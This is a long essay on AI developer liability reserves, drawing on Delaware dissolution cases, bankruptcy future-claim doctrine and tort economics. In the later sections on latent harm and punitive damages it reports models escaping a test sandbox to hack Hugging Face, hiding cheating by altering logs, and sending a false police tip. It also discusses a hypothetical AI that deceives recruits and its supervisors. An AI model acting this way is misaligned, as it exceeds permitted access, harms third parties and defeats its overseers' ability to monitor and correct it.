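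The existing tests also make it easy for managers to report too little. Scott Taub, then a senior accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a conference in 2004 that he was surprised how often companies recorded a loss of zero until they announced a large settlement. Companies have an understandable motive, since an accrual can show the other side how much they expect to pay. A duty to reserve that depended on the company's own accruals would have the same problem and probably make it worse, because each dollar accrued would then tie up a dollar of cash.

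The worry about hidden profits is also a good reason to restrict accruals, because a company that records an inflated loss in a good year can reverse it in a bad year and look steadier than it is. The worry applies much less to money in a trust that the company cannot take back at will. A developer could pay $10 billion into such a trust and report it as a restricted asset, without recording a loss. If it also got no early deduction, it would have no tax reason to exaggerate.

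Leaving money idle has a cost that depends on the amount. If the developer with $100 billion put $10 billion into government bonds at 4% instead of investing it in a business that earned 15%, it would give up $1.1 billion a year. The true cost is lower, because part of the 15% compensates shareholders for risk. Developers such as Anthropic already hold a lot of cash, but they want it for computing power, so a reserve would still slow them down. The objection is decisive against a reserve for the full $1,000 billion, because the developer doesn't have that much money.

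I think the point about guesswork is the strongest of the four for AI catastrophes. Asbestos defendants can estimate unknown claims because they have paid thousands of known ones, and nobody has a comparable record for disasters caused by AI. A judge would have little basis for choosing between a probability of 0.1% and one of 2%, and that choice would move the expected harm in the example from $1 billion to $20 billion. But courts don't have to make the estimate. A legislature could set a fixed amount, or a regulator could use a formula based on the size and abilities of a developer's models. Either approach would be crude, but requiring no reserve is also crude.

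Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the test for recording a liability should also decide how much money a company must keep. ASC 450-20 treats these as separate questions. It doesn't allow companies to call accruals "reserves" and keeps that word for assets held for a specific purpose. It treats the choice to hold such assets, buy insurance or do neither as a financial decision that accounting rules don't govern. Company law likewise has its own solvency tests for dividends.

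American insurers have to hold money against next year's hurricanes even though they cannot accrue a liability for them. State regulators set each insurer's minimum capital with a formula that includes a charge for hurricanes and earthquakes.

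## Rules that protect people whose claims are still unknown

Delaware law goes well beyond the narrow rule when a corporation dissolves, or gives up its legal existence. Since 1987, a dissolving corporation has had to provide for some injuries that nobody has reported, and some that have not happened yet, before its shareholders take what is left. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are Delaware corporations, so this requirement would apply to them if they dissolved.

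*In re RegO Co* (Allen, 1992), the first decision under the new law, described the gap the legislature was filling. A defective product might injure someone years after its manufacturer had closed, leaving no company to sue. Courts in different states disagreed about whether the injured person could recover from the former directors or shareholders instead. Victims could end up with nothing, and directors could not be sure when it was safe to pay out the company's remaining money.

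### How a Delaware company closes

Under the Delaware Code, a dissolved corporation survives for at least three years to sell its property, settle its debts and defend lawsuits. It can choose between a procedure supervised by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and a default procedure that the directors run themselves.

In the supervised procedure, the company first writes to every claimant it knows of and advertises in newspapers, giving people at least 60 days to submit claims. The notice must state how much the company paid its shareholders in each of the previous three years. Anyone who receives the letter and misses the deadline loses the claim. If the company rejects a claim, the claimant has 120 days to sue.

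Some contract claims depend on a future event, such as a claim under a promise to cover another company's losses if it is sued. The dissolving company must offer these claimants security, meaning enough assets kept available to pay the claim if it falls due. A claimant who does not refuse the offer within 120 days can collect only from that security. If she refuses, a judge sets the amount of security. For lawsuits already in progress, the judge sets an amount that is "reasonably likely to be sufficient".

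The same standard applies to claims that the company has not heard about, including claims for latent harm, and to claims that have not yet arisen. The company must provide for these claims if the facts it knows make them likely to arise or become known within five years of dissolution. The judge can extend this period to ten years. Unknown claimants cannot come to court, so the judge may appoint a guardian to represent them. The company pays the guardian's fees and the cost of expert witnesses.

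The company then pays the claims it has accepted, sets aside the security and gives its shareholders the rest. If it doesn't have enough money to cover all the claims, claimants with the same legal priority share the money in proportion to what they are owed. A person injured later does not rank below someone injured earlier.

Under the default procedure, the directors decide, without asking a judge, how much to set aside. They must look ahead the full ten years, and a claimant can argue afterwards that the amount was too little.

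Directors who comply with either procedure are not personally liable to the company's claimants. Both procedures also limit what shareholders owe. Suppose someone who owned 1% of the company received $1 million when it closed, and a victim later wins $50 million that the company cannot pay. The shareholder owes at most 1% of the judgment, or $500,000, and no more than $1 million across all claims. Under the supervised procedure, shareholders owe nothing on lawsuits that begin after the three-year period or any extension the court grants.

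The protections for directors and shareholders do not cancel a victim's claim against the company itself. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), people with asbestos claims sued a company more than ten years after it dissolved in 1999 without notifying creditors or providing for future claimants. According to National Law Review, Delaware's Supreme Court held that these protections were irrelevant because the victims had sued the corporation. The claims had some value only because the company still had unused insurance.

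### RegO's valves

RegO made valves for tanks of liquefied gas, and some of its products stayed in use for 30 years. When a gas system exploded, the victims often sued everyone who had made part of it. By the mid-1980s RegO faced judgments worth millions of dollars. It sold almost all its operating business in January 1989 and dissolved three days later.

RegO proposed to put everything it had left, about $36 million, into a trust for claimants. Its actuaries had estimated in 1988 that people would keep bringing claims until 2027, at a total cost of $564 million to $657 million. Because the money would earn interest until it was paid out, RegO would have needed $103 million to $116 million at the time to cover them all. An actuary working for the guardian later put the figure at $57.6 million, which was still more than the trust would have held.

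Allen still let RegO use the supervised procedure, because RegO was offering all its assets and refusing would not have produced more money. RegO wanted to pay existing claims in full and up to $500,000 for each later accident, with anything above that waiting until the trust closed. The guardian objected that the trust would probably run out of money in about eight years, while people would go on being injured for decades. With a $300,000 limit, the trust could probably pay something to every expected victim and would fully compensate about 95% of them.

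Allen adopted the lower limit and refused to approve a trust that favoured existing claimants over future ones in the same class. Some people with serious injuries would have to wait for part of their money so that people not yet hurt could have a share.

RegO's actuaries could make these estimates because the company had a long record of accidents. A developer might eventually have similar records for common harms from chatbots.

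The law has since become less protective of people whose claims arise long after a company dissolves. When Allen decided the case, a company had to provide for claims likely to arise before the statutes of limitation expired. That set no practical end date, because the time limit for suing usually starts with the injury and a valve can fail decades after its sale. In June 1994, the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 266* replaced that standard with the five- and ten-year periods. If RegO had dissolved under the current wording, its duty to provide for future claims would have ended in 1999 at the latest, 28 years before its actuaries expected the last claims.

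### Altaba's data breaches

Altaba is the company that remained after Yahoo sold its internet business to Verizon in 2017. Hackers repeatedly broke into Yahoo's customer database between 2012 and 2016, and the 2013 breach affected about three billion accounts. Altaba dissolved in October 2019 with billions of dollars in assets and several unfinished lawsuits over the breaches.

In 2020 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, asked to pay shareholders about $5.6 billion before the court had finished deciding how much the company had to set aside for claims. It proposed to keep $50 million for Canadian users, a figure it had agreed with the lawyers in an Ontario class action. Lawyers in a rival class action in Saskatchewan wanted 1.05 billion Canadian dollars, or about US$800 million. They estimated that 1.05 million affected users lived in four provinces where people can claim damages for a privacy breach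 without proving a loss, and said courts had awarded at least 1,000 Canadian dollars per person in past cases.

Laster (2020), in *In re Altaba, Inc*, told the company to hold back the full amount of its users' claims if it wanted to pay shareholders early. The users would almost certainly be unable to recover the money once shareholders had it, while shareholders only had to wait a few months for better information. This reasoning did not depend on predicting that the users would win.

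Altaba had also agreed to pay half the cost of the American class actions, which it and Verizon had settled for $117.5 million. Each company had paid its $58.75 million, but two people were appealing against the settlement. Altaba argued that it did not need to set aside any more money, while Verizon wanted a total of $400 million, including the sum already paid, in case the settlement collapsed. Laster (2021), in *In re Altaba, Inc*, thought the appeal would very probably fail but still ordered $400 million. Because Verizon's claim came from a contract, the security had to be enough to cover the claim if it fell due, however unlikely that was.

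When the Canadian dispute returned to court, Altaba had better evidence because it had settled the Ontario case for $15 million. Laster (2022), in *In re Altaba, Inc*, accepted that the Saskatchewan case would most likely end without any further payment, but again required $800 million in security. He held that the security had to be adequate across the realistic range of outcomes, and so did not base the amount on the most likely outcome or on a probability-weighted average.

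Suppose the Saskatchewan users had a 5% chance of winning $800 million. The average loss would be $40 million, but a reserve of that size would pay them only five cents on the dollar if they won and would not be needed if they lost. Averages work better for a company like RegO, where many separate accidents make the total fairly predictable.

This reasoning seems to favour a large reserve for an AI catastrophe, which would be a single large loss. But the Canadian users had already sued, whereas for a claim that nobody has made, a judge must first find that it is likely to arise. The argument about averages only affects how much to set aside after that.

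Altaba's provision for unknown claims got much less attention. The company proposed $250 million in 2020, but its lawyer could not explain how managers had arrived at the figure. Laster accepted it for the early payment because Altaba had not run a business for three years and Verizon had taken on most of the old liabilities. In May 2021 he approved more than $2 billion in security, including $85 million for unknown future claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yahoo Successor Altaba Must Keep $2.1 Billion Through Winding-Up* (2021). Most of the rest was for federal taxes.

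These amounts are not accruals. Altaba's *Plan of Complete Liquidation and Dissolution* explains that the company did not calculate them under US accounting rules and that the court's standard is generally more conservative. Altaba could therefore hold $800 million for a lawsuit even if it expected to pay a small fraction of that.

Shareholders had to wait for their money. Altaba paid them about $11.6 billion in eleven instalments between November 2020 and May 2025, and the court extended the company's existence until at least November 2026, seven years after it dissolved. Such a delay is a modest burden for shareholders of a company that only has to invest its cash safely and pay it out.

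### Riviera's oil wells

Riviera Resources owned thousands of oil and gas wells. It sold them, paid shareholders about $430 million in 2019 and 2020, and then dissolved with about $27 million left after known liabilities. It proposed to set aside $10 million for unknown claims.

The company's court papers did not mention pollution. When the judge asked about it, its only remaining employee said that the buyers of the wells had taken on the risk and that he knew of no way to estimate it. Laster (2023), in *In re Riviera Resources, Inc*, found it hard to believe that nobody in such a large industry had worked out how often wells leak. He decided to appoint a guardian, who would spend about four weeks asking scientists, accountants and actuaries whether they could estimate the risk at a reasonable cost.

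The decision makes it harder for a company to keep its reserve small by failing to investigate. The company has to show that its reserve is adequate, and Laster thought judges should appoint guardians freely when it has not. He also thought judges should err towards requiring too much security, since too little can leave a victim with nothing while too much only delays a payment to shareholders. A dissolving AI developer could expect similar questions about any obvious danger it left out of its estimate.

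Laster interpreted "likely" in the phrase "reasonably likely to be sufficient" to mean more probable than not. A court could easily give the word the same meaning when deciding whether unknown claims are "likely to arise".

In December 2023 Riviera moved its assets and liabilities into a trust that would complete the closure under the default procedure instead of under a judge's supervision, according to Riviera Resources' *Liquidating Trust; Share Exchange*. It also approved a payment of $19.7 million to its former shareholders, slightly more than the $18.8 million it had estimated when it first went to court. A company that dislikes a judge's questions can therefore switch to a procedure in which no judge has to approve the amount, but its directors then take the risk that a claimant will challenge it later.

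### What Delaware would require of an AI developer

Suppose the developer with $100 billion of assets dissolves today, after releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm within the next ten years. If "likely" means more probable than not, Delaware does not require the developer to keep anything for that disaster. The developer provides for its ordinary claims and gives the shareholders nearly $100 billion. If the disaster happens in the fourth year, the victims have no solvent company to sue. If a judge supervised the closure and did not extend the three-year period, they cannot recover from the shareholders either.

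If the chance were 60%, the claim would count as likely under the same test. The developer could not provide for it in full, so shareholders would probably receive nothing. The expected harm rises from $10 billion to $600 billion between the two cases, but the required security rises from zero to everything the company has. Legislators who wanted to protect people from improbable disasters would need a different test.

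Delaware's rule fits smaller and more frequent harms better. Users might already have followed a model's bad medical advice but not yet become ill, or a model might have exposed personal data without anyone noticing. Such claims could easily be more likely than not to arise within five years, even though nobody can name the claimants.

The number of new injuries after a developer closes depends on how people use its models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, which prevents new conversations but does not undo old ones. A developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Another company that buys the model and keeps it running might agree to pay future claims, as Verizon did for most of Yahoo's. This helps victims only if the buyer can afford to pay.

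### When a future victim has a claim in bankruptcy

A company whose debts exceed its assets is more likely to enter federal bankruptcy than to close under Delaware's procedure. The US Bankruptcy Code defines a "claim" as a right to payment, even if it is disputed or depends on a future event. Judges have had to decide whether someone who has not yet been injured can have a claim.

Having a claim in bankruptcy can be a disadvantage. A person with a claim can share in the company's assets, but if the company reorganises and stays in business, the bankruptcy can also cancel any part of her claim that goes unpaid. A person without a claim gets nothing in the bankruptcy but keeps the right to sue the reorganised company later, though that right may be worthless if the company instead sells its assets and shuts down.

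In *Piper Aircraft* (1995), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama considered a claim for people who might be hurt in future crashes. Piper had gone bankrupt in 1991 with tens of thousands of its planes still flying, so crashes were statistically certain. A buyer for the business wanted protection from the lawsuits. The bankruptcy court appointed a representative for the future victims, and the representative filed a claim for about $100 million.

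The appeals court rejected the claim made for Piper's unidentified future victims. It held that a person has a claim against a bankrupt manufacturer only if she has some relationship with the product, such as contact, exposure or a purchase, before the court confirms the reorganisation plan. The manufacturer's liability must also come from what it did before the bankruptcy. Piper had designed and sold the planes before the bankruptcy, but nobody could link the future victims to them.

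The plaintiff in *Grossman's* (2010), Mary Van Brunt, bought building products for her home in 1977 from Grossman's, a chain of home-improvement shops that went bankrupt in 1997. In 2006, decades after her exposure, she developed symptoms of an asbestos-related cancer and sued. Under an older rule of the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, she had no claim in the 1997 bankruptcy because she could not yet have sued under state law.

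The court abandoned that rule and held that a claim arises when a person is exposed, before the bankruptcy, to the product or conduct that later injures her. Van Brunt could therefore have had a claim for nine years before she knew she was ill. The bankruptcy may not have cancelled that claim, because the Constitution requires fair notice and Grossman's had given the public no warning about future asbestos claims. The court left the lower courts to decide whether it had. In 2012 the appeals court extended its rule to cover exposure after the bankruptcy begins but before a court confirms the plan, which brought the rule closer to the one in *Piper*.

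The two tests usually give the same result for AI claims. A user who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot before the bankruptcy and falls ill two years later probably has a claim under both, because she had contact with the product and was exposed to the conduct that injured her. A company whose network a model broke into without the company's knowledge probably has one too. But if a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital after the bankruptcy is over, patients who had no earlier contact with the model have no claim under either test.

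The two tests might give different results for a subscriber who used the chatbot harmlessly before the bankruptcy and receives dangerous advice from the same model afterwards. Her lawyer could argue that the subscription created the relationship that *Piper* requires, though a court might find an ordinary subscription too weak a connection. Under *Grossman's*, the company would argue that she was not exposed to the harmful advice until after the bankruptcy. The outcome is uncertain under both tests.

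Neither test helps the possible victims of the $1,000 billion disaster if they have had no contact with the model. They cannot share in the $100 billion during the bankruptcy, even if everyone agrees that the model is dangerous.

### The Manville trust and section 524(g)

Asbestos victims got more protection because judges, and later Congress, made special arrangements for them. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still solvent. It faced about 16,000 lawsuits and expected many more, since asbestos diseases often take decades to appear.

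In Johns-Manville's bankruptcy, the court appointed a representative for people who had not yet become ill. The plan created a trust and gave it cash, insurance money, bonds, a large shareholding in the company and a right to some of its future profits. Victims had to claim from the trust instead of suing the company. The company could stay in business and earn money for the people it had injured, rather than selling everything and closing.

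The trust started work in 1988. Its planners had thousands of lawsuits to learn from and expected roughly 100,000 claims at most over its whole life, but it had received more than 150,000 by the early 1990s. It paid the first claimants in full and nearly ran out of cash within two years. After a reorganisation in 1995 it paid 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%.

Congress wrote a version of the arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. A company with asbestos liabilities can move them to a trust, and the court can stop both present and future victims from suing the company. In return, the company must meet several conditions:

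- The court must find that the company is likely to face substantial future demands whose number, size and timing nobody can determine.
- The court must appoint a representative for the people who might make those demands.
- At least 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan.
- The trust must be set up so that it can treat present and future victims in much the same way.
- The trust must be entitled to own a majority of the shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary if specified events occur.

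Section 524(g) avoids the dispute in *Piper* by using the word "demand" for a future request for payment that was not a claim during the bankruptcy. The representative can negotiate for future victims without first proving that they have claims.

An AI developer cannot use section 524(g), which covers only asbestos. A judge could still appoint a representative for people its models might injure, as the bankruptcy court did in *Piper*, but the representative would have the same difficulty showing that those people have claims. Congress could extend the section to AI. A section 524(g) trust would suit injuries that appear over many years, because its managers can change the payments as they learn more. It would be less useful if a sudden disaster followed the bankruptcy, because most victims would claim at once and the company might have no future profits to contribute.

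### Whether a developer's risk reports count as known facts

If a developer dissolved in Delaware, a guardian for unknown claimants would probably begin with the developer's safety research. Developers publish a lot of it, and a published report would be good evidence that the developer knew the facts in it. Whether those facts made a claim likely would depend on the report's contents.

Incident reports are the easiest to use because they describe events that have already happened. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and it could try to find the victims. A guardian could argue about whether the victims had suffered any loss, but not about whether Anthropic knew of the break-ins.

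Test results can also show that claims are likely, even when the failure rate is tiny. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous dosage advice once in every 100,000 medical conversations, and users have 500 million such conversations a year. The model then gives about 5,000 dangerous answers a year, and if one in a hundred causes a serious injury, about 50 people are injured. The developer can expect these injuries even though, like RegO, it cannot name its future victims.

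A warning that a model might help someone build a biological weapon gives a guardian weaker evidence, because it shows only that the company took the possibility seriously, not that the event is more likely than not. If the report containing the warning rated the risk as low, the directors would cite that rating as evidence that they need not keep any money for that risk. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are even weaker evidence.

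A developer could still try to keep its reserve small by not testing its models, and *Riviera* only partly prevents this. The outside experts a guardian can consult know much more about leaking oil wells than about how often a particular model fails. Laws requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would therefore also make a Delaware-style reserve work better.

### Companies that are still in business

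Delaware applies these rules only to companies that are closing. The usual reason is that an operating company will still be there to be sued. A closing company makes its last payment to shareholders and ceases to exist, so any money it fails to set aside is no longer available to later claimants. An operating company can pay later victims from future sales or new investment. Anthropic's growth, for example, helped the authors who sued it.

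That is a good argument against making a healthy developer set aside money for every small claim it expects. It doesn't work for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The victims need the company to be able to pay, and one that goes bankrupt after the accident may be little better for them than one that dissolved before it.

Legislators could not apply Delaware's rule unchanged to operating developers. Altaba's money was going to its shareholders, so holding back too much did little more than delay their payments. An operating developer would otherwise spend the money on computing, staff and safety research. If a judge followed *RegO* and required it to dedicate all its assets to future victims, it would have to stop doing business and would lose the income that might have paid those victims.

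If the rules apply only once a company closes, it may already have paid out most of its money. Riviera had $27 million left when it dissolved, which Laster calculated was only 6% of what it had before it began paying its shareholders.

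## Catastrophic, latent and never-claimed harms from AI

Requiring an operating AI developer to keep money available for future claims would help some victims far more than others. Someone who hasn't yet noticed an injury could eventually collect in full. If a disaster caused losses ten times what the company is worth, its victims could collect at most a tenth of their losses. Some harms would leave nobody to claim compensation, however much money the company held.

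### Why a developer with too little to lose takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a simple economic model of how careful a company will be when it might cause more harm than it can pay for. The company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, and the company has assets y. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But it can't pay more than it has, so if y is less than h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead.

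The company stops spending on care when the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected payments. If its assets are a tenth of the possible harm, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm. Society would benefit from further spending until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. It can pay at most $100 billion of it. If the developer could halve the chance by spending $2 billion on safety, expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is well worth $2 billion to society. But the developer's expected payment would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it would not take the precaution if it looked only at its own costs.

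A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the $2 billion precaution as reasonable care, taking it saves the developer the whole $1 billion of expected payments, but that is still less than the precaution costs.

| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, including the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
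| Society | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Developer under strict liability | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer under negligence | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The developer would take the precaution under negligence if it had more than $200 billion to lose, but under strict liability only if it had more than $400 billion to lose. This counts against strict liability for frontier AI. Porcaro (2026) supports strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, arguing that it would spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. But negligence has the advantage only if the court identifies the right precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil points out that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that followed normal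 industry practice might therefore escape liability without spending the $2 billion.

Strict liability gives a developer even less reason to reduce the size of a disaster than to reduce its likelihood. Suppose the developer could spend $2 billion on a way to shut down a runaway model quickly, limiting the damage to $500 billion. Society would again save $5 billion on average, but the developer would save nothing, because a disaster of either size would take its whole $100 billion.

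The same gap affects whether a developer releases a model at all. If a release is worth $3 billion to the developer and nothing to anyone else, and its expected harm is $10 billion, society is better off without it. The developer releases the model anyway because it expects to pay only $1 billion.

Real shareholders can lose more than a company's cash, because a ruinous accident also destroys the value of its future profits. At the November offering price, Anthropic's shareholders would lose about $1.1 trillion. A 1% chance of ruin would cost them $11 billion on average, so they would have good reason to pay for the $2 billion precaution. The prospect of this loss deters carelessness, but it provides little compensation because most of the value would be gone by the time victims sued. The deterrent would also be far too weak if the possible harm were $10 trillion.

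### What a reserve can do about a catastrophe

As ordinarily read, neither the narrow rule nor the wide rule requires a reserve for the $1,000 billion disaster. A legislature could require a reserve equal to the expected harm, but that would be $10 billion, enough to cover 1% of the victims' losses.

A reserve also adds nothing to what the developer owns. If the developer would have kept the $100 billion anyway, the victims collect $100 billion with or without a reserve. The reserve helps them only if the developer would otherwise have spent the money, paid it to shareholders or owed it to other creditors. Adding money from outside the developer would require insurance or a pooled fund.

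Keeping assets in place can still preserve some incentive to be careful. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. If the developer would have only $10 billion left when it struck, its expected payment would be $0.1 billion, and halving the risk would save it $0.05 billion. If it instead had a $50 billion reserve and no other assets, halving the risk would save it $0.25 billion. This works only if the owners get the money back when no disaster happens. A trust that never returned the money would give them no reason to be careful, because they would lose it either way.

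Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a related rule, under which people may carry on a dangerous activity only if they have at least a set amount of assets. In the model, the rule works by excluding those with the least to lose, who would also take the least care, but it doesn't make anyone who qualifies more careful. A $50 billion minimum would exclude an AI start-up with $1 billion, but the developer with $100 billion would still refuse the $2 billion precaution.

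The best minimum asset requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm. Someone whose assets are just below the full harm already bears almost all the risk and behaves almost as well as society would want. Excluding them prevents little harm and may lose a valuable activity. Companies can raise more capital to meet a requirement, which weakens the case against a higher minimum, but raising capital costs money. A minimum of $1,000 billion would prevent the developer in the example from releasing its model.

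### Harm that surfaces late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

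OpenAI had missed earlier signs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen models reach the internet without permission. An outside researcher later found that OpenAI's models had been probing Hugging Face since at least 13 May, using two hijacked accounts, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face*.

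Anthropic knew about its three break-ins before the victims did, but Hugging Face knew about the attack on it before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker. If a duty to reserve began only when the developer knew of its own role, OpenAI's duty would have begun on 20 July. If the duty also covered what the developer should have known, it might have begun weeks earlier, since a thorough investigation of the June alert could have uncovered the probing that took place in May.

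Anthropic took even longer, 72 days, to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Nothing came of that tip, but if a similar one led the police to arrest an innocent man, he might not learn for years, if ever, that an AI model had started the investigation.

A developer can usually afford to reserve for latent harms like these. For example, the model whose bad dosage advice seriously injures about 50 people a year would leave its developer with about $125 million of unreported claims at any time, if half of those people eventually claim, the average claim costs $1 million and people take five years to come forward. This is about 0.1% of $100 billion. Only the wide rule would cover these claims.

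Finding out what happened is the harder problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that opaque development practices make it difficult to establish who should be liable after an accident. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of what its models had done. The transcripts showed that the models had tried to alter records of their own actions to hide cheating. If OpenAI had kept poorer records, or deleted them after a few days, it might never have traced the attack to its own test. A reserve for latent harms would therefore work much better if developers also had a duty to keep such records for years.

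### When the time to sue runs out

American states set time limits for lawsuits, commonly two or three years for personal injury. If the limit always ran from the injury, many people with latent harms would lose their claims before they knew they had them. Many states therefore apply a discovery rule to at least some kinds of claim, so that the limit runs from when the victim knows, or reasonably should know, that she has an injury and what caused it.

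The time limit on a claim can start before the injured person knows that anyone did anything wrong. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran learned in January 1969 that an antibiotic he had received at a government hospital had probably damaged his hearing. In 1971 another doctor told him that the hospital should not have used it, and he sued in 1972. The Supreme Court held that he was too late, because the two-year limit on his claim had started in 1969.

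People harmed by AI, such as someone whose bank login a thief steals with a model's help, may know about the loss long before they know who caused it. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the deadline to sue generally keeps running even if the victim doesn't know who the wrongdoer is. A victim can sue unnamed defendants and identify them later, but few people would start a lawsuit with no idea whom they were suing. Courts can extend the deadline if a wrongdoer deliberately hid its role, but that may not help when the developer didn't know its role either, as was the case with OpenAI for about a week.

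Some states also have a final deadline, called a statute of repose, for certain claims. It runs from the defendant's act, such as selling a product, whether or not the victim has noticed an injury. If a ten-year deadline applied to a chatbot's advice, a person who followed the advice in 2026 and fell ill in 2037 would have no claim.

A statute of repose makes reserves easier to manage because the company knows when it can release the money, but it does so by cancelling the claims of people whose injuries take longest to appear. Legislators would have to set the length of the reserve together with the deadline for suing. Money held after the deadline would benefit nobody, while a reserve that ended before it would leave some people with valid claims and no fund to pay them.

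### Harms that produce no claimant

A compensation fund pays people who come forward and show that they suffered a loss it covers. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $30 from each of ten million people. The total loss is $300 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $30. A class action could combine the claims, but only if someone first discovered that the thefts were connected and identified the model involved. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell (2005) cites a survey in which victims in the American tort system received only 42% of what defendants paid.

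For other harms, the law gives nobody a right to sue. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model and Chinese laboratories learn from it. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay.

Public enforcement can address some of these harms because it doesn't need an injured person to bring a claim. Sabin reports that in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. If a state proves that a developer broke the law, it can often collect a penalty without working out what each victim lost. A reserve could help secure those penalties if the rule counted the state as a claimant. But public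 enforcement does little about harms that result from lawful conduct or that nobody discovers.

A fee would apply even when nobody can trace the harm. Weil compares AI with climate change. A carbon tax suits climate change because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil expects harms from AI to be easier to trace, but the risk each developer adds is much harder to measure. A flat fee of 1% of revenue would cost Anthropic about $810 million a year at its October rate, but a careful developer would pay the same percentage as a reckless one.

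Fines and compensation after the event cannot deal with human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect or receive the money. They would also fail if a disaster left survivors but no working courts. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier, when their models cause smaller accidents.

### Charging developers for disasters that did not happen

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. Weil would use them when an accident shows that a developer risked something far worse.

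In Weil's example, an AI system recruiting for a risky drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each and sue. The court finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

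A large developer could pay $2 billion but not $1 trillion. Weil's proposal turns the risk of a future disaster into a claim that someone has already made, so even the narrow rule could require a reserve for it once the developer can estimate the award.

The amount must also reflect how often such cases reach court. A $2 billion award covers the whole expected harm only if every deployment like this one leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the same incentive.

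The proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the developer with $100 billion faces an average of 100 near misses for every $1,000 billion catastrophe. Since the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, it would have one near miss on average, and an award of $10 billion per near miss would make it pay for the whole expected harm. If the $2 billion precaution halves both risks, it saves the developer at least $5 billion, so the developer takes it. But if near misses were no more common than catastrophes, the award would have to be $1,000 billion, which the developer could not pay.

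The incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses are fairly common when models act outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have said their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Sabin. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. These incidents are much weaker evidence that near misses would come before a catastrophe if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, since their first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Weil accepts that if warning shots are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

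Someone also has to sue, and companies that do business with a developer may prefer cooperation or a private settlement to a trial. OpenAI (2026), for example, announced the Hugging Face attack under a headline about the two companies partnering to address it. The threat of punitive damages would still give such companies a stronger position in settlement talks.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the full proposal, describes two obstacles in existing law. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for calculating them from a disaster that never happened. The size of the awards is also a problem. In the drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards well above nine times would be constitutional.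 Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance*, it had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit would probably remain.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits without changing what it would do if it had a chance to seize control. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This condition is sensible, but it gives the jury another difficult question.

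Punitive damages would do little for the victims if the catastrophe happened. In Weil's example, the $2 billion goes to the hundred people in the drug trial, which leaves the developer with $2 billion less to compensate anyone it injures later. A legislature could instead put the money into a fund for later victims, but $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss.

### Rules before release or money at stake

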